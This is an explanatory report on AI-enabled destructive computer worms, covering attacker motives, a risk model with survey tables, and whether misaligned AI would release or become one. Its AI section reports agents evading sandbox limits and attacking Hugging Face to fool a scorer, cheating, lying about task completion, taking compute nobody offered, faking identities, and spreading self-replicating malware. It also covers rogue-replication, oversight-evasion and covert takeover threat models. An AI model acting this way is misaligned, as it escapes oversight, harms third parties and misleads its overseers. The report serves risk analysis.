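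People are less likely to mistake a worm attack for an accident, whether or not the worm uses AI. WannaCry put a message on every infected screen, and a terrorist group could do the same. The Counter Extremism Project's *The Cyber Terrorism Risk* argues that attackers would have to hit many targets at once, for a long time, to create real terror. This is difficult for hackers who break into each system by hand, but a worm is designed to attack many systems at once.

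AI does little to remove the other obstacles. Hospitals closed by a worm would provide distressing images, but a bombing is still more dramatic, and a vehicle attack takes almost no preparation. These methods give terrorists a high T, the value of their best alternative to releasing a worm. The Counter Extremism Project article notes that better policing of ordinary terrorism could lower T and push groups toward unconventional weapons. AI also would not reduce a group's reliance on the internet.

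A group that wants territory or political concessions would have good reasons not to release an uncontrollable worm. Those reasons matter less to people who make no demands and want no supporters.

### People who want destruction for its own sake

The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), describes several kinds of people who might try to end civilization or kill everyone if they had the means:

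- Apocalyptic believers think they have a religious duty to bring about the end of the world.
- Misguided moral actors conclude that ending life would be right, for example because it would end suffering.
- Radical environmentalists want to destroy industrial society, or humanity, for the sake of nature.
- Idiosyncratic individuals act on private grudges or hatred, as some school shooters do.

An AI worm harms people only indirectly, so it is a poor tool for killing everyone. It would better suit someone who wants to bring down industrial society. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995, had that goal. He wrote that revolutionaries should use modern technology only to attack the technological system, and an AI worm would meet that condition.

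Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, calls such people the "apocalyptic residual" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), meaning actors who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. He argues that if a technology ever let almost anyone cause mass destruction, deterring nearly everyone would not be enough. A data-damaging worm is less extreme than the weapons he has in mind, so more people would probably be willing to use one. Many who would never set off a nuclear bomb might persuade themselves that wiping computers is not really violence.

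In 2025 the FBI began using the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for crimes that stem mainly from hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. The term covers crimes by members of 764, an online network that pushes children into harming themselves. By May 2025 the bureau was investigating about 250 people connected to 764 and similar groups. Some extremism researchers consider the category too broad. Most of these crimes bear little resemblance to releasing a worm, but an uncontrollable weapon would be unusually well suited to someone who wants indiscriminate chaos.

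That same month, a man who thought life itself was wrong bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four other people, but the clinic's embryos survived. Prosecutors said he had used an AI chatbot to research explosives.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, came much closer to mass killing. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. The group had thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money. It tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, but apparently made no one seriously ill. Its anthrax was a harmless strain that veterinarians use in vaccines.

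Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. The group's attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands. The subway attack could have killed far more people if the sarin had been purer and released less crudely. Aum continued even after its own members were poisoned in earlier operations.

Aum also had programmers. In 2000 Japanese police discovered that companies connected to the group had written software for dozens of firms and several government agencies. There is no sign that anyone used this access for a destructive attack. But by then Asahara and most of the people behind the sarin attacks were in custody, so the lack of an attack is weak evidence of what Aum would have done at its most dangerous.

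ChaosGPT is a more recent and less serious example. In April 2023 an anonymous user instructed an AI agent built on OpenAI's models to destroy humanity and gain power over the world. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons, tried and failed to recruit another AI agent, and posted threats on Twitter. The episode is evidence that someone will give an AI system such a goal when the system can't achieve it. The user probably expected the agent to fail and may have meant it as a joke or a warning, so the episode is poor evidence that the same person would release a working weapon. But someone could still cause harm by giving such a goal to a dangerous agent they believe is harmless.

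### Why threats work poorly

Governments can threaten a state's territory or trade, and they can seize a gang's money. They have much less to threaten when an attacker has no country or income to protect and expects to die or go to prison anyway.

Even the risk of blowback may not deter such an attacker. In the first section's invented example, expected blowback lowered the value of release by 4, to 2.6. Someone who hates their own society wants harm at home, so the same 4 becomes a gain and release is worth 10.6. If that person also ignores punishment, release is worth 13, compared with 4 for the best targeted attack.

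Such people can still be discouraged if they expect to fail. Many want to be remembered, and a worm that stops spreading before anyone notices it would not achieve that. Good defenses may therefore do more to discourage them than heavier sentences.

### Are they too few, too incompetent or too easily caught?

The usual reply is that very few people want mass destruction, most of them are incompetent, and police catch many of the rest. The record supports much of this. Aum failed with biological weapons despite its resources, and the Palm Springs bomber killed only himself.

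Small numbers are less reassuring when one person can do the damage. The risk depends on how many people have both the wish and the ability. If one in a thousand people with the wish has the ability today, and AI raises that to one in fifty, the number of capable attackers grows twentyfold even if no more people have the wish. The wish and the ability may also occur together more often than chance would suggest. In July 2025 the FBI warned about the Com, a loose online community of mostly young people. Some of its members hack companies, while others extort children or arrange violence.

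Aum's failures are also an imperfect guide to software attacks. Its members had to make and handle dangerous materials in secret laboratories, where a mistake could poison them. Someone with a worm can copy it perfectly, test it on their own computers and try again after each failure. An AI model could also help correct mistakes, and it would shorten the work, leaving the attacker less time to lose interest and friends or family less time to notice.

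The strongest evidence for the reply comes from 2017. Any skilled hacker could download the National Security Agency's leaked exploits, yet no lone hacker is known to have used them in a destructive worm on the scale of WannaCry. Someone released EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked tools but had no destructive payload. Its author abandoned it after news reports described it as a doomsday weapon. In 2019, Microsoft warned that attackers could build a worm around a Windows flaw called BlueKeep, but no major worm appeared.

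These cases suggest that people with both the skill and the wish to cause worldwide damage were rare. They don't show that there were none, because patches were available in both cases and turning an exploit into a reliable worm took considerable work, much of which AI could do.

Arrests provide the least protection. It is still unknown or uncertain who wrote nine of the 17 worms. Kaczynski avoided capture for 17 years, until his brother recognized his writing. Police found de Guzman and Jaschan within days, but only after their worms had spread around the world. A lone hacker doesn't need to recruit accomplices or buy suspicious materials, the steps that often alert police to a terrorist plot in time to stop it. AI companies may notice people who use their models to plan an attack, but not those who run an open-weight model at home.

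## Would a misaligned AI system release or become such a worm?

Nobody has publicly reported an AI system releasing an uncontrollable worm on its own initiative, or becoming one outside a test. In the summer of 2026, however, AI agents broke into a real company, tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and used self-replicating malware on one another in an experiment, all without any human telling them to.

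A self-spreading weapon could come from an AI system by three routes:

- An agent releases a worm as a means of finishing its task. An agent looking for a particular file, for instance, might infect thousands of machines because one of them could hold it.
- An AI system copies itself from machine to machine to keep running or to gain computing power, so the system is itself the worm.
- Someone deploys a hacking agent on purpose and then loses control of it.

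These routes require different kinds of misalignment. An agent that is very persistent and gives too little weight to limits might release a worm just to complete a task. A system that copies itself to keep running needs a goal that outlasts its task, or a task that never ends. When an operator loses control of a hacking agent, people have already supplied the weapon and the intent to attack, so only the limits on the agent have to fail.

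### What is an incentive for a trained system?

Pay and threats influence people because people care about what will happen to them. An AI model is instead trained by software that scores its attempts at tasks and adjusts its parameters to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the score a reward, but the model can't save or spend it, and usually receives no more of it after training.

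"Incentive" here can therefore mean either a habit that training has strengthened, whether or not it still serves a purpose, or that an action would help the system reach a goal it is pursuing. More computing power helps with almost any goal, and a system can't work toward its goal after being shut down, so many goals could give a system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

Training can strengthen the wrong habits because it rewards whatever looks like success to the scorer. Wiblin (2026), explaining research by METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, argues that developers in effect train models to convince people that they have solved a problem. On one programming task, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts once METR made the task hard enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples,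 up from 7 percent for its predecessor.

Another of Wiblin's examples is more relevant to worms. Opus 4.6 was instructed to use a particular older model for part of a task, but the account it was given had run out of credit, so it searched the internet for a free AI model and used that instead. This did no harm, but Opus 4.6 had finished its task by obtaining computing power that nobody had offered it.

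Threats of punishment have a limited effect on such a system. R, the punishment term in the first section's inequality, matters to an AI system only if shutdown or retraining would get in the way of its goal, or if training has taught it to avoid conduct that people punish. However, developers can change a model's incentives directly, which no government can do with a criminal. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. But scorers can penalize only what they detect, and if a model cheats unnoticed, training makes the cheating more likely.

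### Reasons to spread and reasons to stay hidden

METR set out the case for spreading in November 2024, in a threat model it called rogue replication, where AI agents operate outside anyone's control, earn or steal money, obtain computing power, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing very large once agents were capable enough. Copies scattered among many computers would be hard for the authorities to find, and each would let the population do more work.

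A self-directing worm would need less money than the agents METR imagined, because it could run on its victims' hardware, as the University of Toronto prototype did. But it would also be easier to notice, so people would be more likely to try to remove it.

Spreading would make a misaligned AI system easier to discover but harder to remove completely, as an invented example shows. Suppose defenders have a 1 percent chance of noticing any given copy in a month, and that noticing one leads them to search for the rest. With 500 copies, the chance of noticing at least one is about 99.3 percent. If the search then removes 95 percent of copies, a single copy would probably be gone, but about 25 of the 500 would survive and could start spreading again.

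The example treats the copies as independent, which may make spreading look better than it is. If every copy relied on the same flaw or the same server, defenders could stop them all at once. Even so, the example suggests that spreading makes most sense for a system that expects to be shut down soon. A system that nobody suspects and that already has plenty of computing power would give up a good position by spreading.

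The system's aim might also change from copy to copy, just as a built-in limit might. A system with a specific aim could not be sure that later copies would still pursue it, and copies with conflicting aims could interfere with one another.

A capable system might do better by gaining influence quietly. That option would raise T, the inequality's term for the value of the best alternative to release. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the July attack, describes such a strategy in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Agents would establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. They would then draw newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed them more and more of its work. A worm that shut down hospitals would ruin this plan by prompting a widespread search for rogue AI.

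In Cotra's personal view, agents will probably be able to establish such a presence by about February 2027, and the July attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her predictions are about systems that plan far ahead and try to stay hidden, which the agents in July mostly did not do. An agent that releases a worm to finish a short-term task has no long-term position to protect.

### Could such a system keep itself going?

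METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside the companies that build them could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models.

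METR's new report concluded that existing agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. This was a significant change from 2024, when METR's work described what agents might do once they became capable enough.

The agents were much worse at the later steps. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue Claude. According to Wiblin, Rein estimated that the company would catch a model doing anything substantial within days, or weeks at most. Rein also wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for evading Anthropic's oversight, and the company's best internal models could hardly tell which were which. In another test, Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it earned nothing in any of four runs. Being unable to earn money is a serious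 obstacle for a population of agents that has to rent its computers, but less so for a worm that steals them.

METR acknowledges the assessment's limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and the companies could redact private information about themselves. The assessment also ended in mid-March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

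An AI system can copy itself more easily than it can keep the copy running. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could create a working copy of themselves without human help. The researchers gave each system tools for operating a computer and used prompts designed to elicit the behavior. The systems did not have to break into another machine, a step that Palisade Research added in 2026. The Fudan result is good evidence that many models can copy themselves, but weak evidence that they would do so unprompted, since a model that copies itself when prompted may only be following instructions.

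### Harm as a means to an end

The best evidence that agents will attack strangers to finish a task is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, taking a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them.

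OpenAI had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but the agents got around both restrictions. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

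Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. By July 19 they had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents had an oddly narrow motive, which was to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them in the permitted way. METR studied 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Each agent could have more than one motive.

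In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so they broke into a company unnecessarily. A human attacker who releases a weapon after overestimating its benefits makes a similar mistake.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but only a few refused to take part. One wrote that it was "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90 percent joined in.

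These figures are approximate. The investigators had six days on site and could not read so many long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. OpenAI could also remove private information from the published report, although METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

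The attack was not a worm outbreak, because the agents were running on OpenAI's computers. Their activity dropped sharply when many of their runs ended at the same moment early on July 12, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. But people were slow to understand what was happening. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the company did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

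Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a test that also went wrong. AISI had given agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to measure their full abilities, according to its *Incident Report*. It reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8 percent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

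The most serious case involved an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026).

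The agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity puzzle, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that spreading was a goal. But TeamPCP's worms spread through malicious code in shared software, so an agent could start something that spreads widely even if spreading isn't its goal.

Such behavior was no longer rare by the time of these incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

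### Would the copies work together?

Hundreds of copies of one model cooperated against Hugging Face, but in an experiment that Anthropic published the following month, copies of one model fought each other. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic asked three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours, and ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

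Instances of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic describes the malware as self-replicating and increasingly aggressive. The agents were fighting over a single machine that Anthropic had set up for the experiment, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the malware could have spread through other people's networks.

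With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents typically explained their conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. But the most capable models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic notes that these models could take forceful action more quickly.

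Much of the difference between the two cases probably came from whether the agents' goals were compatible. A trick that fooled the scorer would have helped every agent in OpenAI's test, whereas Anthropic's agents could succeed only at each other's expense. Copies of the same model did not always cooperate, and even the agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

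Copies of a worm might coordinate well if they kept the same goal, but if they acquired different goals, they might fight over the machines they infected. Fighting would weaken the worm as a single force, but it could do more damage to the machines' owners than the infection itself.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. Human attackers differ from one another, so one hacker's decision to release a worm is weak evidence of what the next will do. But if one copy of a widely used model decided that a worm was the best way to finish a task, many other copies facing the same kind of task might decide the same.

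### How operators could lose control

An operator who deploys a hacking agent, perhaps a state looking for speed and deniability, could lose control of it if the agent pursues a slightly different goal from the one the operator intended. For example, an agent rewarded in training for the number of machines it disabled might disable a military network and then continue into the hospitals connected to it. It might also treat an order to stop as an obstacle to its mission.

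Defenders could also take over the agent by feeding it false information, corrupting its stored notes or seizing its control channel, and then turn it against its owner's networks. The Hugging Face attack shows that outside messages can easily influence an agent. One agent had noted that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on.

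People can lose control of AI agents even if each one works as its designers intended, because agents can react to one another in ways nobody planned. Automated trading systems did this in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Anthropic saw a similar problem on a small scale when it asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. Each agent checked for an opening so often that together they overloaded the system. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

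An agent that escapes human control doesn't automatically become a lasting worm. To survive, it would have to keep its computers running, obtain more of them, avoid removal and stay focused on its aims, while its former owner and everyone else tried to stop it. Early agents would probably fail at one or more of these.

A military hacking agent would be more likely than a commercial one to have many of the abilities that an escaped system would need. If its operator wants it to stay hidden in an enemy's network for months without contact, it may have to restore itself from backups, find new machines when it loses old ones, and keep working without instructions. Developers would also have to test these abilities, perhaps by giving the agent access to its own model files. METR found in tests that ordinary agents were weak at long-term concealment in early 2026, but a government would be paying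 people to fix that weakness.

### How much do the test conditions explain?

Critics can reasonably object that researchers created the conditions for all of this behavior. Fudan's prompts encouraged copying. Anthropic gave its agents incompatible jobs without warning them. AISI turned off safeguards, and OpenAI points out that the institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the new models' power, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. That suspicion fits poorly with AISI's case, since a government body reported its own test going wrong.

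Safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and software that accompany it in ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

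Yet a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents do so many tasks. Suppose an unprotected agent attacks outsiders in one of every 1,000 very hard tasks, and safeguards reduce this to one in 100,000. A company that ran ten million such tasks would still see about 100 attacks. States and criminals might also remove the safeguards, and anyone can run an open-weight model without them.

AISI named missing instructions as a potential contributing cause of its incident, but they don't explain the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI had clearly instructed its agents to use only the specified flaw and told them that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. In the transcripts that METR checked for this, no agent had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

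Another objection is that none of these agents seemed to want power or survival. A reader who replied to Cotra's article suggested that the system may just be trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating with other agents or hiding information can help with that. The transcripts largely support this reading. Some agents gave up their own chance of success and ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which a system bent on staying alive would be unlikely to do. One wrote "Sacrifice rational" when it agreed to do this under pressure from other agents, even though it still had a very large computing budget.

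But an agent can do serious harm without wanting to survive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such desire, and a worm would destroy the same files whether its creator wanted to survive or only to pass a test. The lack of a desire to survive matters more after release, because a worm that pursued only a task would have no reason to hide once the task was done and might stop spreading by itself.

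That helps only if the agent can finish its task. An agent with an impossible task may never reach a point where stopping seems right, and impossible tasks drove the July attack. During the attack, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

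## How likely is it that at least one actor would release one?

If individual professional hackers could build a worm that destroys data, at least one of them would very probably release it within a year. If only states could build one, the yearly chance is between 7 and 72 percent, depending on whose judgment of states is right. These estimates come from a risk model and a small survey by Halstead and Righetti, who studied how much more dangerous worms would become if AI helped more people build them.

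The model covers data-damaging worms that attackers build with AI's help and release with fixed code. It excludes worms that change their own code after release, so its numbers don't apply to self-directing worms. The numbers are still useful because the model separates attackers' abilities from their motives, and AI is changing abilities much faster than motives.

### How the model works

The model sorts attackers into five classes by the largest operation each can carry out. The number of attackers in each class is a rough estimate from the survey.

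| Class | Typical attacker | Time and budget for one operation | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Hobbyist hacker | Days, up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| TA2 | Individual professional hacker | Weeks, up to $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| TA3 | Criminal gang or well-funded terrorist group with ten experienced hackers | Months, up to $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| TA4 | State with a team of 100, such as North Korea or Iran | A year, up to $10 million | 10 to 50 |
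| TA5 | State with a team of 1,000, such as the United States, China or Russia | Years, up to $1 billion | About 5 |

For each class, the model uses two probabilities. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member could build and launch such a worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would release one that year if able to. Multiplying them gives pᵢ, the chance of an attack from class i. The chance of an attack from any class is then

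P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here 1 − pᵢ is the chance that class i does not attack. The symbol ∏ means multiplying these chances across all five classes, which gives the chance that nobody attacks. Subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that at least one class attacks. Adding the five probabilities instead would overstate the risk, because two classes might attack in the same year.

The last step is to multiply P by the damage. For example, a 20 percent chance of a worm that would cost $10 billion gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year. The model counts only the first major attack because it is hard to predict whether that attack would lead to better defenses or to imitators.

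### Who made the estimates

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates. With help from the Forecasting Research Institute, they also surveyed experts on cybersecurity and AI's effects on it, and superforecasters, who had scored highly in tournaments for predicting world events. The willingness figures come from the survey's second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, when 13 superforecasters but only four experts replied.

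The survey's four respondents are too few to represent their profession, and they were chosen because they were easy to reach, not at random. Some had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the report's own estimates, which kept them from copying those estimates but also from responding to the reasoning behind them. They also had no chance to discuss their answers with one another.

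The questions were also unusual for forecasters. Most were about what attackers would do with an ability they may never have, so nobody will be able to check the answers. Forecasters who have predicted elections well may be less accurate on questions like these.

### Who would be willing?

The table gives the median estimate of willingness from each group. The GovAI column contains the report's own estimates.

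| Class | GovAI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2: individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3: teams of ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4: state teams of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5: state teams of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The figures for individuals are high in all three columns, mainly because there are so many of them. History also supports these figures, since Halstead and Righetti count four to nine destructive worm attacks by individuals from 1998 to 2005, or roughly one a year.

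The columns differ most for organized groups and states, where there are few past cases. TA3 is especially mixed: most criminal gangs have good reasons not to release a destructive worm, but a terrorist group might not care about those reasons, and the class could contain a thousand groups. The GovAI figure of 4 percent is based on no such group being known to have released one. The superforecasters' 90 percent would make sense if each group's chance of doing so in a given year were between 1 in 435 and 1 in 44.

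For TA4, the GovAI estimate is based on WannaCry and the lack of any earlier major worm from North Korea or a similar state. For TA5, it starts from NotPetya, one attack in 26 years, which suggests about 4 percent a year. A second calculation for TA5 covers war between two of the strongest states. Forecasting platforms put the chance of such a war at 0.4 to 4 percent a year, and Halstead and Righetti assume a 20 to 50 percent chance that one side would then use a worm, which gives at most 2 percent a year. This calculation leaves out conflicts between a top state and a much weaker one, such as the conflict that produced NotPetya.

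The experts' figure for TA5 is hard to reconcile with the past. If the chance of an attack had been 35 percent a year throughout those 26 years, the probability of seeing no more than one would have been about 1 in 5,000. With a yearly chance of 3 percent, that probability would have been about 82 percent. The experts may believe that the world has become much more dangerous, or they may have had a more limited worm in mind, such as one aimed at a single enemy in wartime. There were only four experts, so one or two unusual answers could also have shifted the median.

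Opinions also varied widely within each group. For every class, individual answers ranged from close to zero to more than 60 percent. Halstead and Righetti say they have low confidence in their own figures for TA3, TA4 and TA5.

### What cheap capability would change

These calculations assume that every member of the included classes can build such a worm, that nobody else can, and that the classes decide independently. If only TA4 and TA5 can build one, the GovAI figures give a chance of at least one release in a given year of 1 − (0.96 × 0.97), or about 7 percent. If TA2 can too, the chance is 1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.15), or about 86 percent. The next table adds one class at a time, so its last row also includes TA3.

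| Classes able to build the worm | GovAI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| TA4 and TA5 | 7% | 72% | 22% |
| TA3 to TA5 | 11% | 89% | 92% |
| TA2 to TA5 | 87% | 98% | Over 99% |

The disagreement about states matters a great deal while only states are capable. Once individual professionals are capable too, a release is very likely under all three sets of figures.

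For an 85 percent chance that at least one TA2 hacker acts, only about one in 5,000 to one in 50,000 has to be willing in a given year, so the typical hacker doesn't have to be reckless. The GovAI figure for TA5 works out at about 0.6 percent for each of five states. A given state is at least 30 times as likely to release a worm as a given professional hacker, but the hackers as a group are more likely to release one because there are so many of them.

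Deterrence could still help. If it made each professional hacker a tenth as willing to attack, the chance of an attack from TA2 would fall from 85 to about 17 percent, but a tenfold increase in the number of capable hackers would cancel that reduction.

These examples assume full capability, which most attacker classes don't have. The GovAI estimates of the chance that an attacker could develop an elite exploit within a year are 95 percent for TA5, 33 percent for TA4, 6 percent for TA3 and 0.1 percent for TA2. Multiplying the median estimates of willingness, ability to develop the exploit and ability to build the rest of the worm gives a rough yearly chance of an attack of 4 percent using the GovAI figures, 26 percent using the superforecasters' and 38 percent using the experts'.

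The historical rate falls between these results. Since 2009, two data-damaging worms have each caused at least $1 billion in damage, which Halstead and Righetti translate into about 13 percent a year. Both worms relied on leaked exploits. The model considers only exploits that attackers develop themselves, so it leaves out the chance of another leak.

In the survey's main scenario, AI enables a quarter of TA2 hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The model treats all members of a class as equally capable, so it represents this as a one-in-four chance that all of them are able. It then multiplies that by the 85 percent chance that at least one would attack if all were able, which gives about 21 percent. If a quarter of the hackers were able and the rest were not, the chance of at least one attack would be about 38 percent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge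 that it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate part of the model.

Hackers would also still have to build the rest of the worm. GovAI estimates that a TA2 hacker who already has an elite exploit has an 8 percent chance of doing so within a year. If AI helped only with the exploit, the 21 percent would fall to less than 2 percent. But AI that can write elite exploits would probably be good at the remaining programming too, so 21 percent seems closer to what would happen.

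The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A leak or a major war could push several classes of actor to attack in the same year, as the 2017 leak did. If the average risk of each class stayed the same, more years would have no attacks, but some years could have several.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having many capable actors is dangerous even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want only the common good, and who could each take a step that would significantly affect the others. If each acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best, because the agent who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act.

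Suppose ten governments each consider releasing a worm that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the worm's built-in limits make it worth releasing. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40 percent.

The unilateralist's curse applies most directly to people who think they are helping, such as the vigilante behind BrickerBot, but something similar can happen to selfish actors. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the state that releases a worm may be the one that most underestimates the blowback.

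The unilateralist's curse doesn't explain a release by someone who wants chaos, because that person isn't mistaken about the harm. Having more such people still raises the chance that one of them will act. The curse also applies less well to copies of a single AI model, because copies that tend to make the same choices provide few independent chances of error.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. This could restrain a researcher or a cautious government but would not restrain a nihilist. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, defends acting without society's consent in general. An uncontrollable worm is a hard case for that view, since nobody can recall it if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

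### How much damage could one do?

NotPetya cost up to about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of NotPetya or WannaCry could have caused around $100 billion in damage in 2017. They compare several methods, which give very different answers:

- WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before a researcher triggered its off switch. With no off switch and no patch available, 13 more hours at that rate would have been enough to reach all 400 million or so vulnerable computers. At a constant cost per machine, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion.
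- If NotPetya had cost every country the share of its economy that Ukraine's finance minister claimed, the world would have lost $408 billion.
- NotPetya reportedly destroyed 5 percent of Ukraine's computers. The GovAI report puts the cost of replacing 5 percent of the world's computers, at $500 each, at $25 billion. That appears to be an arithmetic error, because 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion.
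- In 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's published three scenarios in which a worm spreads by email and infects roughly 30 to 73 million computers. The losses range from $85 billion to $193 billion.

The trillion-dollar figure is almost certainly too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and defenders start disconnecting networks. Damage also isn't proportional to the number of infections, since a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work. The Lloyd's scenarios imply a cost of about $2,600 per infected computer, compared with an estimated $17,000 for NotPetya.

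Defenses have improved since 2017, so the model's assumed range for the damage from a successful worm today is $10 billion to $150 billion. This range covers only economic losses, not political consequences or deaths caused by disrupted hospitals.

A 7 percent chance of a worm that causes $100 billion in damage means an expected loss of $7 billion a year, and an 86 percent chance means $86 billion. The model's result for the survey's main scenario is lower, because only some TA2 hackers become capable. In that scenario, AI help with elite exploits would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected losses.

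In the survey's first wave, in July and August 2025, respondents also estimated the risk directly. In the scenario with AI help, the median expert gave a 41 percent chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the chance without it. The median superforecaster gave 15 percent, a threefold increase. Expected losses from all data-damaging worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert, and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster.

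Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible, since past attacks imply about $1 billion in damage a year. The increases may be more reliable than the totals, because someone who overestimates the damage both with and without AI can still be right about how much difference AI would make.

### When could AI build elite exploits?

In the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to give a quarter of TA2 hackers this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 for the same forecasts. Halstead and Righetti say the forecasts now look conservative because respondents made them before Anthropic revealed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

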